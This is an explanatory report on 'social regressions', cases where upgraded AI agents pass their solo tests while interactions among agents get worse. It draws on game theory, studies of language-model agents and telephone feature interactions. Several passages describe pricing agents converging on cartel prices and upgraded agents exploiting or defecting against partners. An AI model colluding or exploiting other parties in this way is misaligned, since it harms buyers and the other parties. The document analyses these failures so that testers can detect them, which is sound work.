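# Detecting social regressions when deployed AI agents are upgraded

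## What counts as a social regression

A social regression occurs when upgrading an AI agent makes interactions between agents go worse, even though the upgraded agent does its own work at least as well as before. An AI agent is a language model together with its instructions, memory and tools, and the software that runs it. Companies use agents to order supplies, set prices, arrange meetings and write code, and these agents increasingly deal with other agents. Owners upgrade their agents often because makers release new models several times a year.

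Suppose a furniture maker has an agent that buys timber from five suppliers, each with its own selling agent. The company moves its agent to a newer model and lets it see every past order instead of only the last ten. On the company's tests, the new version reads quotations more accurately, finds the cheapest acceptable offer more often and makes fewer mistakes on order forms. But in its dealings with suppliers, it now brings up every late delivery of the past two years and asks for a discount. The suppliers' agents respond with longer delivery times and higher opening prices, which the buying agent records as further grounds for complaint. Within a month, orders that used to take two messages take twenty, and a third of them fall through. A reviewer who read any single message would find little wrong with it.

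### Terms and definition

An upgrade is any change meant to make an agent more capable: a new model, more memory or context, more reasoning, a new tool, or a new channel for reaching other agents. The context window is the text a model can take in at one time. Persistent memory is information that the agent's software saves outside that window and later puts back into it. Written reasoning is the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers.

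The competing pricing agents in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) had a typical small memory. Each round, an agent received a table of the last 20 rounds, plus a plan and a lesson it had written for itself the round before, each at most 40 words long. An agent's history length is the number of past rounds it can see, which was 20 in this study and varied from 0 to 80 in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Game theorists use "agent" more broadly, for anything that picks actions according to a strategy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this older sense, since its players are short programs that a language model wrote in advance.

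A solo test examines one agent with no other adaptive agent present. The furniture maker ran only solo tests. A test in which the agent answers recorded messages from a supplier is still a solo test, because the recording stays the same whatever the agent replies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, observed that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A group outcome is a measure of how well things go for a stated set of parties when agents interact. The tester has to choose this measure before the upgrade, because anyone who looks through enough measures afterwards will find one that fell.

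Write S(a) for the average score of agent a on its solo tests, and W(a₁, …, aₙ) for the average group outcome when agents a₁ to aₙ interact. An upgrade replaces a with a′. It causes a social regression when

S(a′) ≥ S(a) and W(a′, a₂, …, aₙ) < W(a, a₂, …, aₙ),

with everything except the upgrade the same on both sides of each comparison. Where several agents receive the upgrade, a′ takes the place of a in several positions. Both quantities have to be averages because language models answer with some randomness, and two runs of an identical group can end differently. The number of agents belongs in the description of W as well. Nothing guarantees that four agents and four hundred behave alike, and whether there is a size beyond which further agents change nothing is a question that *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) treats as crucial for large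 deployments.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split in its formal framework, giving each agent its own utility and the whole system a separate objective. W corresponds to the system objective, but S differs from the individual utility, which is what an agent gains inside the interaction. An upgraded agent may well gain more there while the others lose more than it gains, so its higher gains are not evidence against a social regression.

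Huang and colleagues also reserve the term "emergent risk" for failures that nobody can predict from any single agent in isolation, and Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that studying agents one at a time cannot fully explain what a collective does. The definition above requires only that the tests a company actually ran found no decline and that the agent's dealings got worse. The furniture maker's problem therefore counts as a social regression, even though a better solo test, such as one that counted how often the agent raised old complaints, might have caught it.

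### Whose welfare counts

A loss of cooperation is not always a social regression, because in price competition sellers cooperate by keeping prices high at buyers' expense. In Lee's version, four sellers each offer one product that costs 1 to supply, and they set their prices at the same time. Buyers divide among the four products, favouring the cheaper ones, or buy nothing. At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone, and each earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge 2.05, the price a single monopolist would choose, each earns 0.20. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

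The sellers face a social dilemma, in which each gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. Here, cooperating means keeping prices at 2.05, which makes the sellers a cartel. At that price, the share of buyers who purchase nothing rises from under 2 percent to almost 24 percent. With Lee's parameters, the standard formula for buyers' gains under this kind of demand gives a loss of about 0.66 per buyer, while the four sellers jointly gain about 0.48. An upgrade that moved the sellers' agents from the lower price to the higher one would therefore raise W if W counted only sellers, but lower it if W counted only buyers or both groups. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) likewise describes high prices among such agents as benefiting firms and harming consumers. Hammond and colleagues list collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation,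 as a separate failure from miscoordination between agents that share a goal and conflict between agents that do not.

The tester must therefore specify which parties W covers, and that is a value judgement no test can settle. A trade association and a competition authority could agree on every measurement of the same upgrade and still disagree on whether it was a regression. The parties who matter will usually include the principals, which is Hammond and colleagues' term for the people or firms on whose behalf the agents act. They will often also include outsiders, such as buyers who have no agent.

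Testers also have to choose how to combine the parties' results. Willis and colleagues use W, the total payoff of all players over all rounds, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest total the game allows and 1 the highest. Even when nobody outside the group can be harmed, W can rise while cooperation falls. In one of their games, a disaster is averted if at least half the players contribute, and any contributions beyond that half are wasted, so an upgrade that reduced the surplus would lower cooperation and raise W. Profit measures can also mislead. Lee's main index of collusion is 0 at competitive profit and 1 at monopoly profit, but it also drops below 0 when prices rise so high that most buyers leave. Lee reports prices separately because a tester who interpreted a falling index as an improvement would miss the worst case for buyers.

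### What falls outside the definition

If the new purchasing agent misread quotations, its dealings with suppliers would suffer, but S would also fall and the ordinary tests would catch the problem. This would count as a loss of skill rather than a social regression. The solo tests can separate the two only if they cover enough skills. If the upgrade had damaged the agent's grasp of delivery dates and no test covered dates, S would hold steady while W fell, and a loss of skill would be mistaken for a social regression. S should therefore cover every skill that the interaction requires.

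Drift is a fall in W while the agent stays the same version. It can happen because the agent's memory fills up, its partners adapt, or timber becomes scarce. Comparing W in live use before and after an upgrade cannot separate drift from the upgrade's effect. Evaluators can separate them by running the old and new versions over the same period with similar partners. A fall in W caused by records accumulating under an unchanged memory limit is drift, but raising that limit is an upgrade.

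An outsider's attack, such as a forged message that tricks the agent into paying a false invoice, can also ruin a group outcome, but by itself it is a security problem, not a social regression. But some upgrades make an agent easier to cheat. If the same dishonest party is present in both comparisons and W falls only with the new version, the upgrade caused the fall, and it counts as a social regression.

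### The games that experimenters use

Real interactions are hard to repeat under identical conditions, so most experiments use small games with fixed payoffs. Liu and colleagues use four, and this section uses their numbers for all four. The agents choose at the same time, see the results, and play again with the same partners. After each round there is a 99 percent chance of another, up to a limit of 500 rounds, and the agents know the percentage. Repetition matters because agents can respond to a partner's earlier choices. The cooperation rate is the share of all choices that are cooperative.

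In the prisoner's dilemma two players each cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's points and then the other's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| **Defect** | 300, 0 | 100, 100 |

Whatever the other does, defecting pays 100 more. Both players reason alike and end with 100 each when they could have had 200.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of three players has one point and either keeps it or puts it in a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally, including those who contributed nothing.

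| Own choice | Neither of the others contributes | One contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Keep** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A player who stops contributing gains half a point, and each of the others loses half a point. The temptation to stop grows with the size of the group. Willis and colleagues double the pool, but in their groups of 256 a contributor gets back less than a hundredth of the point it gave.

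They also use a shared-resource game in which each player takes either a modest portion or twice that from a common stock, such as a forest, and what remains grows back. A full stock recovers completely by the next round if everyone takes the modest portion, but it is permanently gone after one round if everyone takes double.

In the trust game, one player usually hands over money and the other then decides how much to return. Liu and colleagues change it so that both players make a single choice at the same time, though their roles remain unequal.

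| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 10, 10 | 2, 6 |
| **First player defects** | 20, 0 | 4, 4 |

Only the first player has an incentive to exploit a cooperative partner; the second does best by cooperating if it can count on the first to cooperate. In the table, the players' points total 20 both when they cooperate and when the first player takes everything, so measuring W as a total would not detect an upgrade that replaced fair dealing with exploitation.

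In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, each player receives that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, with 2 points added for the lower claimant and 2 taken from the higher. Against a claim of 5, a claim of 4 earns 6 and leaves the other player with 2. The same reasoning favours 3 against 4 and 2 against 3, so it leads both players to claim 2, although they would earn 5 each if both claimed 5. Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5 as cooperation. A pair that settles on 4 therefore has a cooperation rate of zero while earning four-fifths of the best joint result, so anyone assessing a report of "collapsing cooperation" in this game also needs to check the points.

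### Who gets the upgrade

A single upgrade can have three different effects on W, depending on how many owners have adopted it. If one owner upgrades while all the others wait, the result is W(a′, a, …, a). If everyone upgrades, it is W(a′, …, a′). The third case is a mixed population, in which many upgraded and older agents interact, or agents from different makers do. Markets are probably normally mixed because, as Lee points out, competing firms buy their pricing tools from different vendors, who build on different models.

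In a prisoner's dilemma, the effect of an upgrade can depend heavily on how many agents receive it. Suppose the old version always cooperates and the new one always defects. When one owner upgrades, that owner's earnings rise from 200 to 300 and the partner's fall from 200 to 0. The upgrade looks like a success to the first owner, even though total earnings drop from 400 to 300. Once the partner upgrades too, each earns 100. The first owner now earns half as much as before the upgrades, even though its own agent has not changed since its earnings rose to 300.

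The harm from an upgrade can rise and then fall as the upgrade spreads. Hammond and colleagues give the example of driving on the left or on the right, where everyone is safe as long as they all follow the same convention. If an upgrade switched agents from one such convention to another, they would pass a test among only old agents and a test among only new ones, and fail only while both versions were deployed together.

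Sometimes the effect appears only when the rollout is complete. In German fuel markets with two stations, Stephanie Assad and co-authors found in 2020 that profit margins did not change when only one station adopted pricing software, but rose by 28 percent when both did. A trial at one station would have missed this increase. A later version of the study, which Harrington (2024) quotes, reports the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

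## Theory: how a better agent can make a worse group

Game theory offers several explanations of how an upgrade can keep S steady while lowering W. Most of them rely on the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The competitive price of 1.33 in Lee's market is an example. An equilibrium need not be good for the people involved, and an upgrade can move a group from a good one to a bad one without making any agent less skilful. Each explanation depends on assumptions, and when they don't hold, the same upgrade may do no harm or may help.

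### New actions

Suppose two agents book time on a machine that both their owners need. The booking system serves them in turn, and each agent earns 3. Then a new tool lets an agent jump the queue.

| | Other waits | Other jumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Jump** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

While neither agent has the tool, both wait and the total is 6. If one owner installs it, their agent earns 4 by jumping instead of 3 by waiting, the other earns nothing, and the total falls to 4. The second owner then has good reason to install it too, because jumping raises their agent's payoff from 0 to 1, and the total falls to 2. A solo test would have favoured the tool both times, because an agent with no rival loses nothing by booking faster.

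Each installation raises the adopter's payoff by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 3. A tool that found unused slots, instead of taking someone else's, would raise the total payoff without lowering the other agent's. The calculation also assumes that the agents cannot retaliate later and that there is no fee for jumping. A fee of more than 1 per jump would bring back turn-taking.

Taking the action away has the same effect. *Changing the Game* (2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a designer removes the option to defect. The players may not need a designer, since Deng and Conitzer's *Disarmament Games* shows that players who take turns giving up actions can reach good outcomes that a single player's commitment would not make possible.

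The queue-jumper profits until the other owner catches up, but in other games the upgraded party loses from the start. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a negotiation between Alice, a contract lawyer, and Bob, who is not one. Alice can put loopholes in the fine print, which generally benefit her at Bob's expense. Bob foresees this and insists on a simple contract, which limits the loopholes but makes the deal less flexible. If Alice could credibly promise to leave loopholes out, Bob would have no reason to insist, and each would end up one point better off in the paper's payoff table, however hard the two bargained. If we reverse the example, so that an upgrade teaches Alice's agent to draft loopholes, Alice and Bob each lose a point.

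An upgrade can also move gains from one party to another without changing their total, as in the trust game. In *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025), Ravi buys Sona's car, and he gains 300 while she gains 100. If Ravi has a gun, he instead takes the car for nothing, and he gains 900 while she loses 500. The total is 400 in both cases. Ravi would go back to buying if he expected a legal penalty of more than 600 for taking the car.

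Tools that look cooperative can still make a group worse off. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) cites an earlier result that letting players simultaneously make unlimited promises of payments that depend on the outcome can turn a game with an efficient equilibrium into one with inefficient equilibria. Each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favor, and the promises themselves become a prisoner's dilemma. Adding actions can also help a group if they are designed well. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) proves that a designer who adds the right actions, with the right payoffs, can make a chosen equilibrium better than all the others and more resistant to collusion. Owners who each pick tools for their own agent lack such a designer's view of the whole game.

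### Longer memory

Cooperation among self-interested parties usually depends on memory. The standard result is the folk theorem, which Liu and colleagues cite in a 1986 version by economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin. Suppose players can see past moves and are likely enough to meet again. Then, under mild technical conditions, any average payoffs the game allows can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents.

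The prisoner's dilemma from Liu and colleagues shows why. A player that defects gains 100 in that round (300 instead of 200), but if the partner then defects forever, the player loses 100 in every later round (100 instead of 200). With a 99 percent chance of another round and no cap on the number of rounds, a player can expect 99 more, so the expected loss is 9,900. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. With a history length of 0, the partner cannot react to a defection, so defecting brings no later loss. An upgrade from no memory to a little can therefore make cooperation possible.

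Cooperation is not guaranteed, because permanent defection is an equilibrium of the same repeated game. A cartel price is also an equilibrium in a repeated market, which is one reason economists expect pricing agents with memory to be able to fix prices.

The calculation also assumed that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose instead that 2 percent of moves go wrong, perhaps because a message arrives late or a model misreads it. A strict agent cooperates only if it can see no defection by its partner, and the partner always means to cooperate. With a history length of n, the strict agent sees no defections with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 96 percent for n = 2, 67 percent for n = 20 and about 20 percent for n = 80.

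If we ignore errors in the current round, extending this strict agent's memory from 2 rounds to 80 lowers the pair's average total from 396 points to 320. The strict agent's own average rises from 204 to 280, while its patient partner's falls from 192 to 40. The strict agent's owner would see an improvement, at least while the partner remained patient.

If both agents are strict, the formula no longer applies, because each retaliates against the other's retaliation. With a memory of two or more rounds, the first error, which comes after about 25 rounds on average, ends cooperation almost permanently, so extending memory from 2 rounds to 80 makes little difference. Longer memory does the most damage when a strict agent meets a partner that accepts some punishment without retaliating.

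More memory helps under a more forgiving rule, in which the agent cooperates unless more than a tenth of its partner's visible moves are defections. With two rounds visible, a single error exceeds the limit, so the agent wrongly punishes a well-meaning partner 4 percent of the time. With 80 rounds visible, it takes nine errors to exceed the limit, and wrongful punishment occurs in fewer than one round in 10,000. Real cheats are also easier to detect, because a partner that defects one time in three stays within the limit 44 percent of the time over two rounds but almost never over 80. Whether more memory helps or harms therefore depends on how a model uses it. Liu and colleagues found that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game.

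Theory gives little support to the idea that when one agent gains from memory, its group must benefit too. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, show that in general there is no upper limit on how much a player can gain from never forgetting anything it has learned. But that gain is the player's own and may come at others' expense. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that choosing not to record information has no value for an agent acting alone, though ignorance can be an advantage in a game with other players. If so, testing an agent alone could not reveal how its short memory was benefiting its owner or anyone else.

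### Shared resources

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow every driver down. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same end by one of two routes. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. One route begins with its narrow stretch, and the other ends with it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

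The city then opens a link that joins the two narrow stretches and takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it needs only 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 drivers use both narrow stretches, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that a driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85 minutes, so nobody does. A test with one driver on empty roads would have shown the link cutting the trip from 45 minutes to almost nothing.

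For agents, the link could be a new tool or channel that only upgraded agents can use. The same formulas give the travel times, in minutes, as the upgrade spreads.

| Drivers with the link | Their time | Everyone else's time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

In a trial covering a quarter of the drivers or fewer, the average would be no worse than before, and perhaps slightly better. At every stage, drivers with the link are faster than those without it, so they have a reason to adopt it and no reason to give it up. The 64.7-minute average with 500 users is also the lowest a central planner could achieve. It is only about 19 seconds shorter than the average without the link, whereas letting everyone choose freely makes the average 15 minutes longer.

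The paradox occurs only under narrow conditions. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) explains that it never occurs when a central controller routes traffic to minimise total travel time, and that suitable tolls also prevent it when drivers choose their own routes. In Braess's original example, the new road raises travel time from 83 to 92 when traffic demand is 6, but the paradox appears only if demand is between 2.58 and 8.89. At lower demand the new road does no harm, and at higher demand nobody uses it. A new route that shares no stretch with any existing route never causes the paradox. By analogy, an agent's new tool does not cause this particular harm if it draws on nothing that other agents use.

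Agents that think alike can overload a shared resource even without a new route. Suppose four agents share a resource that can serve two at a time, and serves none if more than two ask. If each agent decides whether to ask by flipping its own coin, three or four ask 31 percent of the time, and the resource serves one agent per round on average. If all four follow the same coin, average demand is still two, but either all of them ask or none does, so the resource never serves anyone. An upgrade that made agents reason more similarly could move a group from the first case towards the second.

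Mori and Johnson (*Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, 2026) offer this as a reason why better models might do worse, and ran the four-agent game with language models. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8 percent, against 31 percent for coin flips. They acknowledge that the two sets of runs differed in more than model size. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the agents ask for the resource too often. In three-agent groups told to be optimistic, overload reached 89 percent, mainly because the agents asked nearly every time. Those agents' choices were almost uncorrelated by Mori and Johnson's measure of similarity.

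In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that scarcity mattered more than sophistication. Seven agents, built on small language models of up to 410 million parameters, competed for a resource with between one and six places. Groups with varied models and the ability to learn overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group when there were places for fewer than about half the agents, but almost never overloaded it when there were places for more than about 60 percent. With a single place, the most successful type of agent won 84 percent of the time, while the system overloaded in about 92 percent of rounds. An owner of such an agent who looked only at its wins would have noticed nothing wrong.

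Varied models raised overload when places were scarce, so these results do not show that similar agents are worse. They also do not cleanly show that intelligence hurts, because Johnson's simplest agents flipped coins weighted by the true ratio of places to agents, which the more sophisticated agents never received. Testers can often find out this ratio before an upgrade, and a test with plenty of capacity may give the opposite result to one with little.

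### Conventions

Agents can fail together even when each would succeed with a copy of itself. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can exchange only a few short hints. Agents trained through self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, can score close to the maximum. They develop private codes, such as treating a hint about colour as an instruction to play the newest card. When researchers pair agents from separate training runs, which is called cross-play, the codes no longer match and scores can fall steeply.

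Suppose ten codes work equally well and each training run settles on one at random. Self-play then always succeeds, but cross-play succeeds only one time in ten. If a population is switching from one code to another and a share p of agents has upgraded, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of random meetings fail. The failure rate is 18 percent when a tenth of agents have upgraded, 50 percent when half have, and zero when all have. Early adopters fail most often. At p = 0.1, an upgraded agent fails in nine meetings out of ten, so its owner will probably notice, unlike the owner of a queue-jumping agent.

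The calculation assumes that agents never change their codes. If two mismatched agents each changed codes with probability one half after every failure, they would match after two failures on average. If both changed every time, they would keep swapping codes and never match. An upgrade helps if it makes agents better at working out a stranger's habits, or if it gives them all a published standard.

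Language models form conventions of this kind. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Ariel Flint and co-authors repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick one of two words. Agents gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and knew nothing about the rest of the group. Groups nearly always settled on one word. For the pair "her" and "his", groups running Qwen or Phi models settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama on "his", although single agents of all four kinds had nearly identical tendencies at the start. Replacing one model with another could change a group's convention even when the two behave almost identically in solo tests. Every group in the study ran a single model, so any claim about what happens when two such models meet is an inference.

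The size of the group affected which word won. In groups of three GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", "African" won 60 percent of the time. It won 72 percent with ten agents, 98 percent with a hundred and almost always with a thousand. Running language models in such large groups would have cost too much, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of its memory, then used those probabilities to simulate the meetings.

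They then derived a mean-field equation, which replaces individual chance meetings with averages and becomes accurate as the group grows:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the sum counts those arriving. The group stays as it is when the two balance for every k, which normally happens when every memory contains only one word. A consensus is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Depending on the pair of words, either one consensus is stable or both are. If both are, the group's starting point determines which one it reaches.

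Chance can still lead a small group to settle on the less favoured word. Large groups are more predictable, and above a critical size, every simulated group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Group size could also reverse a preference. For one pair of words, single Llama agents favoured one, but groups of six or more moved towards the other. A trial with a handful of agents may therefore be a poor guide to a deployment of thousands. Neither word is better than the other in this game, so a change of convention does harm only while both are in use, as with driving on the left or right.

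### Better information

More accurate information can also make everyone worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971, and insurance is the usual example. Suppose two farms lie in different valleys. Rain will fall on only one valley, with equal chances, and the farm there will harvest 100 tonnes while the other harvests nothing. Before the season, the farms' agents can agree to share the harvest, so that each farm is sure of 50 tonnes. Suppose also that the value of a harvest to its owner is the square root of its tonnage, so the first 50 tonnes matter more than the next 50. With the agreement, each owner gets a value of about 7.1, for a total of about 14.1.

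Now one agent receives a perfect weather forecast. It agrees to share only when its own farm will stay dry. Its owner gets 10 in good years and 7.1 in bad ones, an average of 8.5. The unsuspecting partner gets 7.1 or nothing, an average of 3.5, and the total falls to 12.1. Eventually the partner works out that an offer to share always means rain in its own valley, and it stops accepting. Each owner then gets 10 or nothing, an average of 5, and the total falls to 10. The result is the same if both agents have the forecast. Throughout, an agent with the forecast would get a perfect score on a solo forecasting test.

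This result assumes that the forecast changes only who gets the harvest. But a warning might also let the dry farm plant a hardier crop. If that crop yields more than about 17 tonnes, both owners do better with the forecast and no sharing than they did with sharing and no forecast. They also do no worse if they sign the agreement before the forecast arrives and keep to it. Whether such an upgrade is harmful depends on whether anyone can act usefully on the information, and on when it arrives.

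Shared information can also lead agents to make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could handle six jobs a round and the smaller one could handle two. In one test, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one. They had finished 14 jobs after three rounds, although the servers had enough capacity to finish all 16 in two. Groups that weren't shown the request counts finished sooner.

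The same counts helped when the larger server had recovered from a breakdown but its status report still listed it as unavailable, because one agent's success showed the others that the server was working again. In groups running Claude Haiku 5.5, 20 percent of jobs missed their deadline with the counts and 74 percent without them.

In another test, Ezaki and colleagues showed nine remaining Haiku agents a record of one successful request. All nine chose the recovered server, which completed six jobs, while the other server stood idle. Splitting between the servers would have completed eight. Hirshleifer's effect cannot explain this, because the outcome was not an equilibrium. Any single agent could have raised its chance of success from two in three to certainty by switching to the idle server. The record did not lower W either, since it reduced missed deadlines from 30 to 19 percent, but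 the agents gained less from it than they could have. One reason may be that agents built from the same model interpret a shared message alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) also raises this possibility. In two other models, giving each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, spread the requests and increased the number of completed jobs.

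### How often the conditions hold

Theory can show that a harm follows from certain assumptions, but not how often deployed agents satisfy them. The equilibrium calculations assume that agents choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, which language models often don't do. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash played against itself in seven types of two-player game. It reached the best joint outcome in five and did better than equilibrium in nearly all. GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to the best joint outcome in four types, but achieved only about half of the best joint score in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. An agent that cooperates even when defecting has a higher payoff might not use the queue-jumping tool. But it may not cooperate with a different agent, because a model playing itself has an unusually similar partner.

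Many games also have several equilibria, and theory does not determine which one players will reach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the choice among them "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem" and warn against assuming that players reach any equilibrium at all. Hadfield and Koh judged in 2025 that there was too little evidence about how AI agents behave to treat them as economists treat people, and added that small differences from human behaviour can grow when many agents interact.

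Estimates of how often Braess's paradox occurs are weak even for roads, which engineers have studied for decades. Nagurney and Nagurney report a 1983 result that the paradox is about as likely to occur as not, but this applies to networks that satisfy particular assumptions, and it does not show how many real cities satisfy them. They also describe streets whose closure seemed to speed traffic up, including 42nd Street in New York in 1990, but note that controlling demand and measuring travel times on real roads is hard. With agents, testers can at least run the old and new versions under the same conditions.

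## The engineering record: telephone switches and vehicles

Decades before anyone deployed AI agents, telephone engineers dealt with software parts that passed their own tests and then failed together. From the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let telephone companies add features, such as call waiting and call forwarding, to the basic service of connecting two people. A feature interaction occurs when features that each work alone behave wrongly or unexpectedly in combination. Bowen and co-authors at Bellcore, the research company of the regional US telephone companies, described the problem in 1989, and a series of international workshops on it began in 1992. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) reviewed the first ten years of this work in *Feature Interaction* and noted that developers usually test a feature alone or with one particular service. Telephony therefore offers a long record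 of the problems that testing features alone misses.

### Two telephone cases

Suppose Bob has two features on his phone line. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, so that he can switch to it. Call forwarding on busy sends any call that arrives during a conversation to his secretary. Bob is talking to Dana when Alice calls, and his busy line triggers both features. If the switch forwards Alice's call, Bob doesn't hear the tone, and if it plays the tone, the call doesn't ring at his secretary's phone. Each feature would pass a test on its own, because a busy line would then trigger only that feature.

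A ranking can settle conflicts between features. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a system that ranks all the features for busy lines and applies only the highest-ranked one that is ready to act. The lower-ranked feature then does not do what its own description specifies, which is still an interaction, but an intended one. Zave, a telephone software researcher at AT&T, stresses that many interactions are helpful and that the boundary between good and bad ones is often subjective.

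A case with two subscribers is harder. Alice uses a feature called originating call screening to bar calls from her phone to Carol's number. Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy.

1. Alice dials Bob's number.
2. The screening feature on Alice's line compares Bob's number with her list, finds no match and lets the call proceed.
3. Bob's line is busy, so his forwarding feature sends the call to Carol.
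4. Carol answers, and Alice is talking to the person whose number she had barred.

Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, trace this failure to the assumption that the number a caller dials is the number that answers. Screening checks the dialed number, so it protects Alice only if that assumption is true. It stops being true when Bob signs up for forwarding, even though nobody has changed anything on Alice's line.

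The two features may run in different parts of the network and act at different stages of the call, and Calder and colleagues consider such interactions very difficult to detect and resolve. Ranking Bob's features does not help, because one of the conflicting features belongs to Alice. Both subscribers have reasonable wishes, and neither controls the other's line. This is probably the telephone case closest to interacting agents, since each owner's software works and the trouble comes from the combination.

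The harm can also fall on someone else. In Zave's variant, Bob's forwarding feature replaces the caller's number with Bob's, on the grounds that Bob is responsible for that part of the call. Carol has blocked calls from Alice, but Alice's forwarded call still reaches her because it appears to come from Bob.

### The logical definition

Researchers made the idea precise with a definition that du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking*, adopts from earlier work. Write N for the basic telephone service, F₁ and F₂ for two features, and P₁ and P₂ for what each feature must achieve. The sign ⊕ means "combined with" and ⊨ means "meets the requirement". The features interact when

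N ⊕ F₁ ⊨ P₁ and N ⊕ F₂ ⊨ P₂, but N ⊕ F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ P₁ ∧ P₂.

In words, each feature meets its own requirement when it is the only one installed, and with both installed at least one requirement fails.

In the screening case, P₁ is that Alice's phone never reaches Carol's, and P₂ is that calls to Bob reach Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls while Bob is on the phone, no software can satisfy both, so someone has to decide whether Alice's requirement or Bob's takes priority. Other interactions are mistakes that a programmer can correct. In one of Zave's examples, Carol has turned on do-not-disturb, but her phone still rings because the feature doesn't cover forwarded calls. Extending it to those calls would fix the problem.

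This definition resembles that of a social regression. The first two conditions correspond to solo tests that show no decline, and the last to a group outcome that gets worse. But the requirements here are pass-or-fail, so a single bad call proves an interaction, whereas W is an average over many runs. A feature interaction also needs a broken requirement. If the sellers' agents in Lee's market moved to the cartel price, each might still satisfy everything its owner had asked for. This would not count as a feature interaction unless someone had also written a requirement on behalf of the buyers.

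### A catalogue of causes

In the early 1990s Jane Cameron and co-authors, most of them at Bellcore, published a benchmark of known interactions so that researchers could compare methods. Au and Atlee explain that the benchmark sorts its cases by cause and by complexity, which means how many users and how many parts of the network a case involves. The 23 cases, counting one example with two versions as two, divide as follows.

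| Who and what is involved | Cases |
|---|---|
| One user, one network component | 6 |
| One user, several components | 3 |
| Several users, one component | 2 |
| Several users, several components | 8 |
| A customer's feature and the network's own systems, such as billing | 4 |

Ten of the 23 cases need more than one user, so a test with a single subscriber would miss them. The benchmark collects instructive examples, though, so its proportions don't measure how often customers encountered each kind of problem.

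The benchmark gives three classes of cause, including violated assumptions and limited network support. An assumption is violated when, for example, the number Alice dials is not the number that answers. In Au and Atlee's example of limited support, call waiting and three-way calling both need a bridge, a device that joins calls, but the switch provides only one per line. A subscriber who has used call waiting to accept a second call therefore cannot start a three-way call.

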